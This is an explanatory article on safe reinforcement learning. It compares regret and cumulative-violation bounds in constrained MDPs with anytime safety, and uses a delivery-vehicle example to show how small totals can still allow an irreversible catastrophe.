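# Regret and cumulative-violation bounds versus anytime safety when mistakes cannot be undone

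## How a trial-and-error learner is modelled and scored

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies programs which learn by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts on its surroundings, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. It starts without knowing which actions are best, so it will make mistakes. Theorists usually measure these mistakes by proving upper bounds on two totals. Regret is the reward the agent misses over its whole run, compared with a reference policy such as the best safe one. Cumulative violation is the amount by which the agent exceeds a safety limit, summed over the same run. An agent counts as a good learner if both totals provably grow slowly.

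Anytime safety is the general name for stricter criteria that must hold throughout learning, not only on average or at the end. If the agent can recover from every mistake, the choice between these criteria and regret or cumulative-violation bounds depends largely on how much error one will tolerate. The choice matters much more when one of the possible mistakes cannot be undone.

### A delivery agent

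A driverless vehicle, for example, carries ten parcels a day, one at a time, from a depot to a village. For each parcel it has three options. The fast route earns a reward of 1 but runs through a street full of pedestrians. The slow route avoids that street and earns 0.6. The third route crosses a frozen lake and looks like a good shortcut from the depot, but the ice breaks and the vehicle sinks and cannot be recovered. The agent controlling the vehicle starts with no information about these rewards or dangers.

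The three options are the agent's actions. The state is the situation in which it chooses. Only two states matter here, "working" and "sunk", though a realistic model would add position, battery charge, weather and much else. A policy is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability that the action leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the state "sunk", every action earns 0 and leads back to "sunk".

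A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost, and a budget that the total cost must stay within. Let each trip on the fast route through the pedestrian street have a cost of 1, the slow route 0, and the lake crossing 10, which the operator chose to represent the loss of the vehicle. The budget is 4 a day. The agent earns the most within this budget by taking the fast route four times and the slow route six times, which earns 4 + 3.6 = 7.6.

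The budget in a CMDP normally applies to the expected cost, as in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020), whose definitions are typical of the field. Suppose the agent chooses the fast route independently for each parcel with probability 0.4. It then averages four trips a day through the street, which meets the constraint exactly, and earns 7.6 on average. It makes five or more trips on about 37% of days, but none of those days counts as a violation.

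### Regret and cumulative violation

Let V* be the expected daily reward of the best safe policy, 7.6 here. On day k the agent follows some policy with expected reward V_k and expected cost C_k, and the budget is b. Over K days the two totals are

Regret(K) = (V* − V_1) + (V* − V_2) + … + (V* − V_K)

Violation(K) = max(0, C_1 − b) + max(0, C_2 − b) + … + max(0, C_K − b)

For example, the agent takes only the slow route on the first day. It earns 6, which adds 1.6 to its regret and nothing to its violation. On the second day it takes the fast route seven times and the slow route three times. It earns 8.8, more than the best safe policy earns, so its regret for the day is −1.2. Its cost is 7, which adds 3 to its violation. After two days, its total regret is 0.4 and its total violation is 3.

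The negative entry is correct. As Efroni and colleagues remark, an agent that breaks the constraint can collect more reward than the best policy that keeps it, so low regret may come from unsafe driving. The two totals are therefore meaningful only together, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) counts a learning algorithm as performing properly only if it keeps both under control. Some papers also omit the "max(0, …)" from the violation, which would let the first day's unused budget cancel the second day's excess.

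Both totals cover the period when the agent is still learning. Much of the earlier work measured only how good the agent's policy was by the end. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, instead measured how much reward the agent collects while it learns. They studied one continuous run of T steps with no safety constraint, and defined regret as T times the best achievable average reward per step, minus the reward the agent collected.

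The reference policy need not be the best one possible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, measure regret against a mentor, a possibly fallible supervisor whom the agent can ask what to do in its current state. Because regret is relative to the reference policy, zero regret against a reckless driver would not show that the agent drives safely.

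### How fast a total grows

Theorists usually study how an agent's total regret grows with the run length T, rather than trying to predict its exact value. If regret grows like the square root of T, for example, it is 100 after ten thousand steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The following table compares four kinds of growth, using formulas that all give a total of 10 at a hundred steps.

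| Growth of the total | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Average per step at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (T/10) | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Sublinear (√T) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Constant (10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Subconstant (100/√T) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |

Linear regret means that the agent keeps losing at the same rate forever, so in effect it has learned nothing. Sublinear regret, written o(T), means that the average regret per step goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) treats this as the formal meaning of saying that an agent learns its environment. Algorithms with sublinear regret are called "no-regret" algorithms, although their total regret may still grow without limit.

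Plaut and colleagues explain that subconstant growth means the total loss is smaller for runs planned to be longer, even though it never falls during a run. An agent set up for a million steps uses different settings from the first step onwards than one set up for a hundred. If those settings make it careful enough, it accumulates less loss over its whole run than the other agent does over its shorter one. They need subconstant growth because in part of their work each step's loss is an added probability of catastrophe, and they want the chance of catastrophe over the entire run to approach zero as the planned length increases, which a vanishing average loss per step would not guarantee.

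A growth rate also doesn't show how the losses are distributed over the run. If the agent can lose at most 1 per step, a regret of 1,000 after a million steps could come from losing 0.001 on every step, too little to notice, or from losing 1 on each of 1,000 steps and nothing on the rest.

### Repeated episodes and a single life

In most of the literature, a run is divided into episodes, which are stretches of fixed or limited length that each begin from a starting state. Between episodes, a reset returns the agent and its environment to that state, undoing any earlier damage. For the delivery agent, an episode is a day, and the reset puts an undamaged vehicle at the depot every morning.

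Suppose the agent sends its first parcel across the lake on the first day. It earns nothing that day, so its regret is 7.6. The cost is 10 against a budget of 4, so its violation is 6. With a reset, the agent starts afresh the next morning, and if it never repeats the mistake, neither total grows any further because of it. Without a reset, it earns nothing on any later day either, and after a thousand days its regret is 7,600. This linear growth reveals the loss. The violation is still 6, because the vehicle is at the bottom of the lake and no longer drives past pedestrians.

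Researchers call a state like "sunk" a trap, meaning a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it does badly forever. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow linearly once the agent reaches it. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning from demonstrations, gives the example of a robot that has to push an object to a goal but accidentally pushes it off the table. It adds that the environment typically does not label such states or give them a negative reward. The robot therefore gets no signal that this failure differs from earlier ones.

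A catastrophe is an error whose harm no later good performance can repair. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Catastrophes and traps overlap but are not the same. The delivery agent that sinks has made a catastrophic error and is in a trap. If it runs over a pedestrian and drives on undamaged, the error is also catastrophic, but the agent is not in a trap and may still earn high rewards later. Its regret will then reflect the death only if someone has included it in the reward.

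Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual interval between resets in research at 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot is a few seconds to a few minutes. Someone has to carry out each reset, so a robot learning to close a door needs a person to open it again after every success. If that person wanted to step in only every few hours or days, the agent would have to manage 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets. When Sharma and colleagues ran existing algorithms with few interventions, the algorithms struggled and often got stuck in one part of their environment.

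Other researchers have removed resets more selectively. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) contrasts independent episodes with a continuing setup, a single uninterrupted stream of experience. It drops the resets that happen after a fixed time but keeps those that a particular state triggers, such as a fall, because learning to stand up again may be impossible with the rewards these tasks use. Learning still sometimes failed. In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) go further and give the agent one trial without any intervention. In their example, an agent has to retrieve an object from a building after a disaster, and it may know the building as it was but not the new obstacles. They found that algorithms designed for ordinary episodes often fail to recover once they enter unfamiliar states.

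The episodic model is still valid in a simulator, where the agent can be reset after each failure and losing a thousand simulated vehicles wastes only some computing time. Kosoy's objection applies when a simulator does not capture the physical world well enough for training, and the agent controls a spacecraft or assists in surgery. An episodic guarantee then assumes that many fatal mistakes are acceptable.

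### Learning in context

Developers usually try to prevent fatal mistakes in the world by separating training from use. The agent makes its mistakes in a laboratory, and the developers then freeze it so that the version customers receive no longer experiments. This separation does not work for some systems, because they keep learning after they have been frozen.

Most present-day agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights after each batch of experience. An in-context learner keeps its weights fixed and improves because its input, the context, contains the history of its actions and their results. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary policy draws its action from π(· | S), where S is the present state, and an in-context learner draws it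 from π(· | S, C), where C is the context. For the delivery agent, C would be a log such as "slow route, reward 0.6, cost 0; fast route, reward 1, cost 1". The agent's choices improve as the log grows. If someone deletes the log, the agent loses everything it has learned about the village, because none of it was stored in the weights.

Researchers have not settled how a fixed network can do this. The leading hypothesis, Moeini and colleagues report, is that the network implements a learning algorithm in its forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an action. Developers train this ability before deployment in two main ways. They train the network to imitate records of other algorithms improving as they learn, or they train it by reinforcement on many different tasks, with its own history as part of the input. Early forms of the idea date from 2016, and the name dates from 2023.

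For safety, it matters whether an agent explores during training or in use. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) observe that a conventional agent is used on the task it trained for, whereas an in-context learner explores and learns new tasks during use. They conclude that the constraint must hold while the agent adapts as well as for its final behaviour, and they write it as a limit on the expected cost of each test episode. Agents built on large language models can work in the same way. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) have them explore an unfamiliar environment for a limited number of interactions before they attempt the task. Exploring first does not guarantee that the exploratory actions are harmless.

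In the standard tests, the context can span several episodes, so the environment resets to its starting state while the agent keeps its log. A deployed agent can easily lose its log when its session ends, while the effects of its actions remain, such as a vehicle left in a lake.

Suppose someone has proved that an agent's regret and cumulative violation will both stay below 1,000 over a million steps, and proposes to let it learn while deployed. What can the operator infer from such small totals about the chance of a single irreversible event?

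## Proofs that regret and violations stay small

Researchers use "violation" for several different sums, so two theorems can have the same bound on violation, such as the square root of the number of episodes, and still permit very different behaviour.

### What counts as a violation

Suppose the delivery agent makes four trips through the pedestrian street one day and then drives onto the lake. The day's cost is 4 + 10 = 14, which is 10 over the budget. A reset puts an undamaged vehicle at the depot the next morning, and on each of the next ten days the agent makes only three street trips, which is 1 under the budget. There are two ways to add up these eleven days:

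Signed violation = (14 − 4) + 10 × (3 − 4) = 10 − 10 = 0

Hard violation = max(0, 14 − 4) + 10 × max(0, 3 − 4) = 10 + 0 = 10

In the signed sum, ten cautious days cancel the day on the lake. The hard sum, which is the Violation(K) defined earlier, keeps the full 10. Efroni and colleagues point out that a bound on the hard sum also bounds the signed sum, but not the other way round. The gap between the two can grow without limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a learner that alternates between slightly over and slightly under budget. If the delivery agent alternates between five and three street trips a day for 1,000 days, its signed violation is 0 and its hard violation is 500.

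*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) measures signed violation, even though its formula contains a "positive part". The formula adds up the signed differences before replacing a negative total with zero, so cautious episodes cancel unsafe ones.

A second choice is between expected and actual cost. Most of these theorems use expected cost, as the earlier definitions do. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses the states the agent actually visited and the actions it chose, but still assigns each action its average cost. If one street trip in a hundred causes an accident with a cost of 1 and the rest cost nothing, every trip adds 0.01 to the sum, including the one with the accident.

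They also apply the limit to each step rather than to the whole episode. A daily budget of 4 lets the delivery agent make four street trips if it takes the slow route on the other six. If the limit were 0.5 per trip, each street trip would exceed it by 0.5, and the day's violation would be 2 because the slow trips would not offset the excess.

### Optimistic estimates

Much of the later work builds on the algorithms that Efroni and colleagues analysed in 2020. One of them, OptCMDP, keeps a record of every visit to every state and action. Before each episode it goes through the following steps:

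1. It estimates the average reward, the average cost and the transition probabilities for each state and action, and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. After n visits the width of an interval is roughly proportional to 1/√n.
2. It assumes the most favourable values inside those intervals, with high rewards, low costs and convenient transitions.
3. It finds the policy that would earn the most reward within the budget if those assumptions were true.
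4. It follows that policy for one episode and adds the results to its record.

The proof relies on all the true values lying inside their intervals, which happens with high probability. The best safe policy's estimated cost is then no higher than its true cost, and its estimated reward is no lower than its true reward. The algorithm can therefore always choose this policy, so if it chooses another, that one must have an estimated reward at least as high. The reward lost is at most the amount by which the chosen policy's estimated reward exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy's estimated cost is also within budget, so its true cost can exceed the budget by no more than the error in that estimate.

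These errors shrink as the visits accumulate. If the error in episode k were 1/√k, the errors would add up to about 199 over 10,000 episodes and about 2,000 over a million. The total grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, which is where the square root in the theorems comes from. The argument limits each episode's excess separately, without relying on cautious episodes to cancel unsafe ones, so the bound holds for hard violation.

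Optimism also leads the agent towards whatever it has not tried. Before the first crossing, the delivery agent has no evidence against the lake route, so OptCMDP assigns that route the highest possible reward and the lowest possible cost. The theorem limits the total regret and violations from such experiments when a new vehicle is available each morning, but it does not rule out the first crossing.

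That limit can stay loose for many episodes. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the bound for OptCMDP as H²√(S²AK), leaving out constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. With 20 states, five actions and five steps, this is about 1,118√K. If each step costs at most 1, no agent can exceed its budget by more than 5K over K episodes. The bound drops below 5K only after 50,000 episodes.

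The other drawback is the amount of computation. Before every episode, OptCMDP solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, in which the number of variables is proportional to S²AH. With 10,000 states, five actions and five steps, S²AH is 2.5 billion. Efroni and colleagues also analysed a version with only SAH variables, or 250,000 in this case, but its bound has a much larger constant term.

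### Putting a price on cost

Most practical algorithms avoid the linear program by replacing the budget with a penalty. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ when the agent goes over budget and lowers it when the agent stays under. This is the primal-dual method, in which the policy is the "primal" variable and λ is the "dual" one. For any fixed λ, the agent has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a constraint, which is much easier to solve.

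A small calculation without the lake shows what can go wrong, even when the delivery agent knows all rewards and costs and only has to learn the right price, the multiplier λ. A street trip is worth 1 − λ and a slow trip 0.6, so the agent takes the street for all ten parcels if λ is below 0.4 and for none if it is above. The multiplier starts at 0. After each day, it rises by 0.03 for each unit of cost above the budget of 4, or falls by 0.03 for each unit below.

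| Day | Multiplier | Street trips | Cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +6 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 10 | +6 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 10 | +6 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 10 | +6 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0 | −4 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 10 | +6 |

On day 9 the multiplier is back at 0.54, and days 4 to 8 repeat forever. Over those five days the cost averages exactly 4 a day and the reward 7.6, the same as for the best safe policy. After 1,003 days the signed violation is 18 and the regret is −7.2, both left over from the first three days. The agent is nearly perfect by those two measures, but it went over budget on 403 days. Its hard violation is 2,418 and still growing at a constant rate.

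Real primal-dual algorithms use smaller steps for longer runs, and some change the policy gradually instead of switching it, but Yu, Lee and colleagues note that the oscillation still happens in practice. Efroni and colleagues analysed two such algorithms and obtained square-root bounds for both regret and violations, but only for signed sums. They did not think a more careful analysis of the same method would fix this, because the weakness came from the known convergence results for the underlying optimisation method. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

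These proofs also need Slater's condition, which requires that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. The agent does not have to know this policy. The gap between the policy's cost and the budget, called the margin, limits how high the price has to go. Using only the slow route lowers the delivery agent's daily reward by 1.6 and keeps its cost 4 below the budget, so the right price can't be more than 1.6/4 = 0.4. If the margin were tiny, the price might have to be enormous, and many of the bounds would get worse.

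### Safety margins that shrink

An agent can reduce its hard violation by aiming for less than the full budget. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) use this idea in FlexDOME, an algorithm from *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. In episode t, FlexDOME subtracts a safety margin ε_t from the budget. The margin starts large, when the agent knows little, and shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor. It is about half its initial size by episode 64 and about a tenth by episode one million.

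FlexDOME is a primal-dual algorithm, so it also has to control the oscillation. It adds two penalty terms, one that favours policies with some randomness and one that discourages a large multiplier. The first would encourage the delivery agent to mix fast and slow trips on the same day instead of making ten of one kind. The weights of both penalties also shrink over time.

In simplified form, the proof shows that the excess in episode t is at most

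max(0, error_t − ε_t)

where error_t combines the agent's imperfect estimates, the remaining oscillation and the distortion from the penalties. The schedule for ε_t makes the margin shrink no faster than the error. After some point the margin covers the error in every single episode, so the expression is zero and the total stops growing. Earlier researchers had used margins too, but they let the sum of all margins offset the sum of all errors. That is enough for signed violation, but a large margin in one episode does nothing about a hard violation in another.

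The agent earns less reward as a result, because it leaves part of the budget unused. The margins add up to roughly T^(5/6) over T episodes, and the regret bound is of the same order. For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, whereas √T is 1,000. The average loss per episode still goes to zero, but very slowly.

Zuo, Wang and He call the hard violation "near-constant", meaning that it does not grow with T except through logarithms. The bound can still be large, because the proof allows the largest possible violation, H, in every episode until the margin is small enough for the tightened budget to be achievable. There are on the order of (H³C)³ such episodes, times a logarithmic factor, where C depends on the size of the problem. For episodes of only five steps, H⁹ alone is almost two million.

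In simulations with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode, FlexDOME's hard violation stayed almost flat, while two earlier primal-dual algorithms oscillated and their total violations kept rising. With a fixed budget, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than the better of the two. The experimenters multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too conservative. The results therefore support using a shrinking margin, but they do not test the margin for which the theorem holds.

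Hard violation can stay nearly constant with a regret bound smaller than T^(5/6). *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) lists an older algorithm, CV-OPS, whose regret grows like √T while its hard violation stays constant apart from logarithms. CV-OPS first searches for a policy that is well within the budget, breaking the constraint during the search, and then uses that policy to keep its later exploration safe. If the agent knows such a policy from the start, it can avoid violations altogether with high probability. The violation bound for CV-OPS is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the budget. That factor is 16 for a margin of 0.5 and 10,000 for a margin of 0.1.

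FlexDOME has higher regret, but in return its regret bound also excludes cancellation, so episodes with unsafely high rewards can't offset bad ones. Its guarantee also extends to the agent's final policy, a property called last-iterate convergence. Many primal-dual proofs cover only the average of all policies used during the run. In the multiplier example, the average policy over the repeating days 4 to 8 is the right mixture of routes, but the agent does not use it on any of those days.

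### No credit for cautious episodes

Signed sums allow cancellation because the multiplier falls whenever the agent is under budget, which reduces the penalty for the next violation. Two other results from 2026 change this update rule.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) studies agents whose rewards and costs may change arbitrarily between episodes, as if an adversary chose them. The transition probabilities stay fixed, but the agent does not know them. "Linear" means that rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of known features of each state and action, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states.

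Their algorithm for hard violation keeps a running score Z. After episode k, it calculates

Z_(k+1) = Z_k + max(0, estimated cost − budget) − R_k

and the multiplier rises exponentially with Z. An episode under budget adds nothing and earns no credit. The score falls only through R_k, a correction whose size the algorithm calculates from the present and past multipliers. If Z starts at zero, the total estimated excess must equal the final score plus the sum of all the corrections. The proof shows that the corrections add up to about √K and that the final score cannot be much larger than that. Once the estimation error is included, regret and hard violation both grow like √K. The best previous algorithm for a similar setting had bounds of K^(3/4), which at a million episodes is about 31,600 instead of 1,000.

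The result does not require Slater's condition, but it does require full-information feedback. After each episode, the agent must learn the reward and cost of every action in every state, including those it did not try. The delivery agent would learn the cost of crossing the lake each evening, even if it had not crossed. Under bandit feedback, the more common assumption, an agent learns only the consequences of its own actions. Yu, Wei and Lee say that a modified version works with bandit feedback for the costs if the costs come from a fixed distribution.

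The other restriction is that the reference policy must satisfy the constraint in every episode. If it only had to do so on average over the run, no algorithm could keep both totals sublinear. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that, when both losses and constraints are adversarial, the best known algorithms keep violation sublinear but measure regret against only a fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of the best reward. With a margin ρ of 0.25, that fraction is one fifth. A bound of √K may therefore look better than another only because it uses an easier comparison.

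Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh use a multiplier with no memory. They study contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information about the situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Its choice does not affect the next situation. In their application, a supervisor chooses which of several ready-made controllers should fly a drone or heat a building, based on current conditions.

Before each choice, the algorithm predicts the loss and cost of each controller. If its preferred way of choosing is predicted to stay within the budget, it gives cost zero weight. Otherwise it searches for the lowest weight, up to a fixed maximum, that brings the predicted cost down to the budget. If the predicted cost jumps from above the budget to below it at some weight, the algorithm mixes the ways of choosing on either side of the jump so that the predicted cost equals the budget. The weight depends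 only on the current predictions, so a long cautious period has no direct effect on it.

If the prediction errors grow only logarithmically, regret and hard violation both grow like √T, up to logarithmic factors. A small Slater margin worsens the regret bound but not the violation bound. The proof also limits how much a reckless agent can lower its regret by exceeding the budget. The agent can beat the best safe policy only in rounds where it goes over budget, and by at most a fixed rate times the excess. For the delivery agent, this rate is the 0.4 found above. Seven street trips exceed the budget by 3 and earn 1.2 more than the best safe policy.

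In simulated tests with a four-rotor drone and a building, the hard violation was six to nine times lower than with methods whose penalty weight responds to signed violations, and the regret was similar or lower. The basic version meets its budget on average over all conditions, so it may exceed the budget in strong wind and compensate in calm weather. A second version, with bounds of the same order, applies the budget to each set of conditions separately. Other research still uses long-term constraints. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026), for example, seeks square-root bounds on regret and violation without Slater's condition.

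### Limits on every step

With step-wise constraints, the agent has to consider both what an action costs and where it leads. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues call an action safe if its average cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to still has a safe action. Their algorithm, Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE), first treats every action as possibly safe. It rules out an action when even an optimistic estimate of its cost is over the limit, or when the action has led to a state with no safe actions left.

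The hard violation again grows like √K in general, but only logarithmically, or as a power of a logarithm, if every action over the limit exceeds it by at least some fixed amount Δ. The agent needs about 1/Δ² attempts to recognise an action that exceeds the limit by Δ, and each attempt adds Δ to the violation, so the action adds about 1/Δ in total. Actions further over the limit therefore add less total violation. An excess of 0.1 takes around 100 attempts to recognise and adds about 10, while an excess of 0.01 takes around 10,000 attempts and adds about 100.

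Rare dangers take much longer to detect. Suppose an action has a low cost itself, but once in a thousand times it leads to a state whose only available action is 0.1 over the limit. The agent needs about 100 visits to that state to recognise the problem, and so about 100,000 attempts at the original action. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues prove that any reliable method needs about that many attempts in suitably constructed environments, so the delay is not a defect of SVAE. They also avoid using the variation in past costs as evidence of safety, because a dangerous action can look consistent until its first high-cost outcome.

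The following table compares the results. T is the number of episodes or rounds, and the rates leave out logarithms and all factors that do not depend on T.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Main assumptions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues | √T | √T, hard | Fixed averages; some safe policy exists | Own actions only |
| Primal-dual versions, Efroni and colleagues | √T | √T, signed | Fixed averages; Slater's condition | Own actions only |
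| CV-OPS, listed by Zuo and Stradi | √T | Constant, hard | Rewards may change arbitrarily, average costs fixed; Slater's condition | Own actions only |
| FlexDOME, Zuo and colleagues | T^(5/6), without cancellation | Near-constant, hard | Fixed averages; Slater's condition | Own actions only |
| Adversarial linear CMDPs, Yu and colleagues | √T | √T, hard | Known features; some policy is safe in every episode | Full information |
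| SVAE, Zuo and colleagues | √T | √T per step, or logarithmic if every excess is at least Δ | Fixed averages; some safe policy exists | Own actions only |
| Cancellation-free SquareCB, Pandit and colleagues | √T | √T, hard | No lasting effects of actions; accurate predictors; Slater's condition | Own actions only |

All the algorithms in the table except SquareCB assume episodes with resets. Agents that run without resets need different proofs, with assumptions about whether they can recover from their mistakes.

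### Why researchers use these measures

Totals of expected cost are mathematically convenient because a policy's expected cost is a sum over states and actions, weighted by how often the policy leads to them. This is why linear programs and Lagrange multipliers work. Using totals also leaves the agent free to experiment from the first episode. By contrast, Efroni and colleagues found that algorithms that must match a baseline policy at all times perform poorly in practice, because they must repeat the baseline to build up a reserve before they can try anything new.

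When small violations are allowed, the constraint can add almost nothing to the number of episodes needed for learning. Liu, Li and Yang show that an agent can find a policy within ε of the best reward and at most ε over budget in about SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the known minimum for learning with no constraint. If the final policy must not exceed the budget, their bound rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the Slater margin. For the delivery agent without the lake, H is 10 and ζ is 4, so it would need about six times as many episodes. Even then, the agent may exceed the budget while it is learning.

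The measures are also correct for some costs, such as money and fuel, which can carry over from one episode to the next. A company that spends less than planned on advertising on Monday can spend the difference on Tuesday, so signed violation describes its finances accurately. A cumulative limit is similarly natural for network capacity in *Contextual Bandit-Based Decomposition of Network Slice Requirements under Cumulative Resource Budget Constraints* (2026), which applies an argument from Efroni and colleagues to managing communication networks.

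Hard violation, which does not let later slack offset earlier breaches, is the right measure for wear. Zuo, Wang and He give the example of a power grid, where every breach of a limit adds mechanical or thermal stress. Running the equipment gently the next day does not repair the damage. Because the damage adds up across breaches, a small total violation means little damage.

Their other example, automated anaesthesia, fits less well. They note that even a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. Yet ten doses each 1 over the limit add up to the same hard violation as one dose 10 over, although the large dose may be the only one that injures the patient. Yu, Lee and colleagues consider algorithms with hard-violation bounds unsuitable for applications where one violation can cause serious problems.

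## From a small total to the chance of one catastrophe

If a single violation can be fatal, the operator needs to know the probability of one. A total of lost reward or excess cost doesn't directly give that probability. The two are easiest to connect when the loss at each step is the probability of catastrophe at that step, because the total is then a sum of probabilities.

### Survival as a product

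Let p_t be the probability of a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The agent gets through the first step with probability 1 − p_1, then through the second with probability 1 − p_2, and so on. Its chance of surviving all T steps is

Survival(T) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_T)

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set their agent the goal of maximising this product. They point out that the risks at different steps don't have to be independent, because each p_t is conditional on survival up to that step.

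The sum of all the p_t is the total risk. It limits survival from both sides:

1 − total risk ≤ Survival(T) ≤ e^(−total risk)

The left inequality holds because (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b, and the same argument works for each further factor. The right inequality holds because 1 − p is at most e^(−p), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

For a total risk of 0.01, these limits put survival between 99% and 99.005%, so the total is almost the same as the chance of catastrophe. For a total of 1, the limits are 0 and 37%. An agent that takes all the risk on one step is certain to be destroyed, while one that spreads it evenly over a thousand steps has a 36.8% chance of surviving. A theorem that the total is at most 1 therefore guarantees no chance of survival, since it allows certain destruction on the first step.

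The same total is much less serious when resets are possible. If the delivery company has a new vehicle ready every morning, the daily risks add up to the expected number of vehicles it will lose. With a total of 10 over 1,000 days, it can expect to lose ten vehicles, which it may be able to afford. If it has only one vehicle, its chance of still having it after 1,000 days is at most e^(−10), or about 0.0045%.

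### How fast the risk has to fall

The following table shows what happens when the risk stays constant, falls slowly or falls quickly.

| Risk at step t | Total after 1,000 steps | Survival | Total after 1,000,000 steps | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 1,000 | Effectively zero |
| 1/(t+1) | 6.5 | 0.1% | 13.4 | 0.0001% |
| 1/(t+1)² | 0.644 | 50.05% | 0.645 | 50.00% |

A constant risk, however small, ends in catastrophe if the run is long enough. *Reflections on the extinction-explosion dichotomy* (2014), a mathematical paper on population extinction, gives a more general result, that an event is certain to happen eventually if its conditional probability stays above some fixed positive number. This is a problem for agents that explore at a constant rate. Suppose the delivery agent picks a route at random for one parcel in a hundred. One of the three routes crosses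 the lake, so the risk is 1/300 per parcel, and the vehicle has a 37% chance of lasting 30 days.

With a risk of 1/(t+1), most of the factors in the product cancel:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T+1) = 1/(T+1)

The total risk grows only logarithmically, which would be an excellent result for regret. Over a million steps, the risk averages 0.0000134 per step, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about one in a million. Doubling the length of a long run adds only about 0.7 to the total and halves the chance of survival. As the run length goes to infinity, that chance goes to zero. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses a number system with infinitely small quantities and assigns this sequence of hazards an infinitesimal chance of survival rather than zero, but the difference is of no practical use to an operator.

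Averaging the per-step chances of survival is also misleading here. Their geometric mean in this example is 99.9986%. Plaut and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of an earlier result about geometric means. That result implies that the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero, but not that the total does.

Learning from experience often reduces errors more slowly than this. The estimation errors in the previous section shrank like 1/√k, where k is the episode number. If the risk in episode k were 0.01/√k, the risks would add up to about 2 after 10,000 episodes and 20 after a million. The chance of survival would fall from 14% to about two in a billion.

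The agent has a positive chance of surviving forever if the infinite sum of the risks is finite and no single risk equals 1. With a risk of 1/(t+1)² at step t, that chance is exactly one half. *Reflections on the extinction-explosion dichotomy* gives the example of an accident whose probability falls by 1% of its current value each year. If the risk is 1% in the first year, the risks over all years sum to 1, and the chance that the accident never happens is 36.7%.

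Risks can fall this quickly if someone keeps adding protection. *Survival Strategies* (2008) describes keeping copies of data on hard drives and adding one more drive every year. Suppose each drive independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and the owner replaces failed drives from the remaining copies. The chance of losing every copy is 10% in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.1% in the third. The sum of these yearly chances never exceeds 0.112, and the data have an 89% chance of surviving forever.

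A finite total risk is still not enough for near-certain safety. To have a 99% chance of survival, the agent must keep its total risk to about 0.01. A theorem that bounds the total by a constant doesn't guarantee this, because the constant could be 0.01 or 1,000. If an agent takes a risk of 1/T on each of T steps, its total risk is always 1, and its chance of survival stays near 37% however long the run. With a risk of 1/T^(3/2) per step, the total is 1/√T, which is 0.01 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.001 for a run of a million. This is the subconstant growth described earlier.

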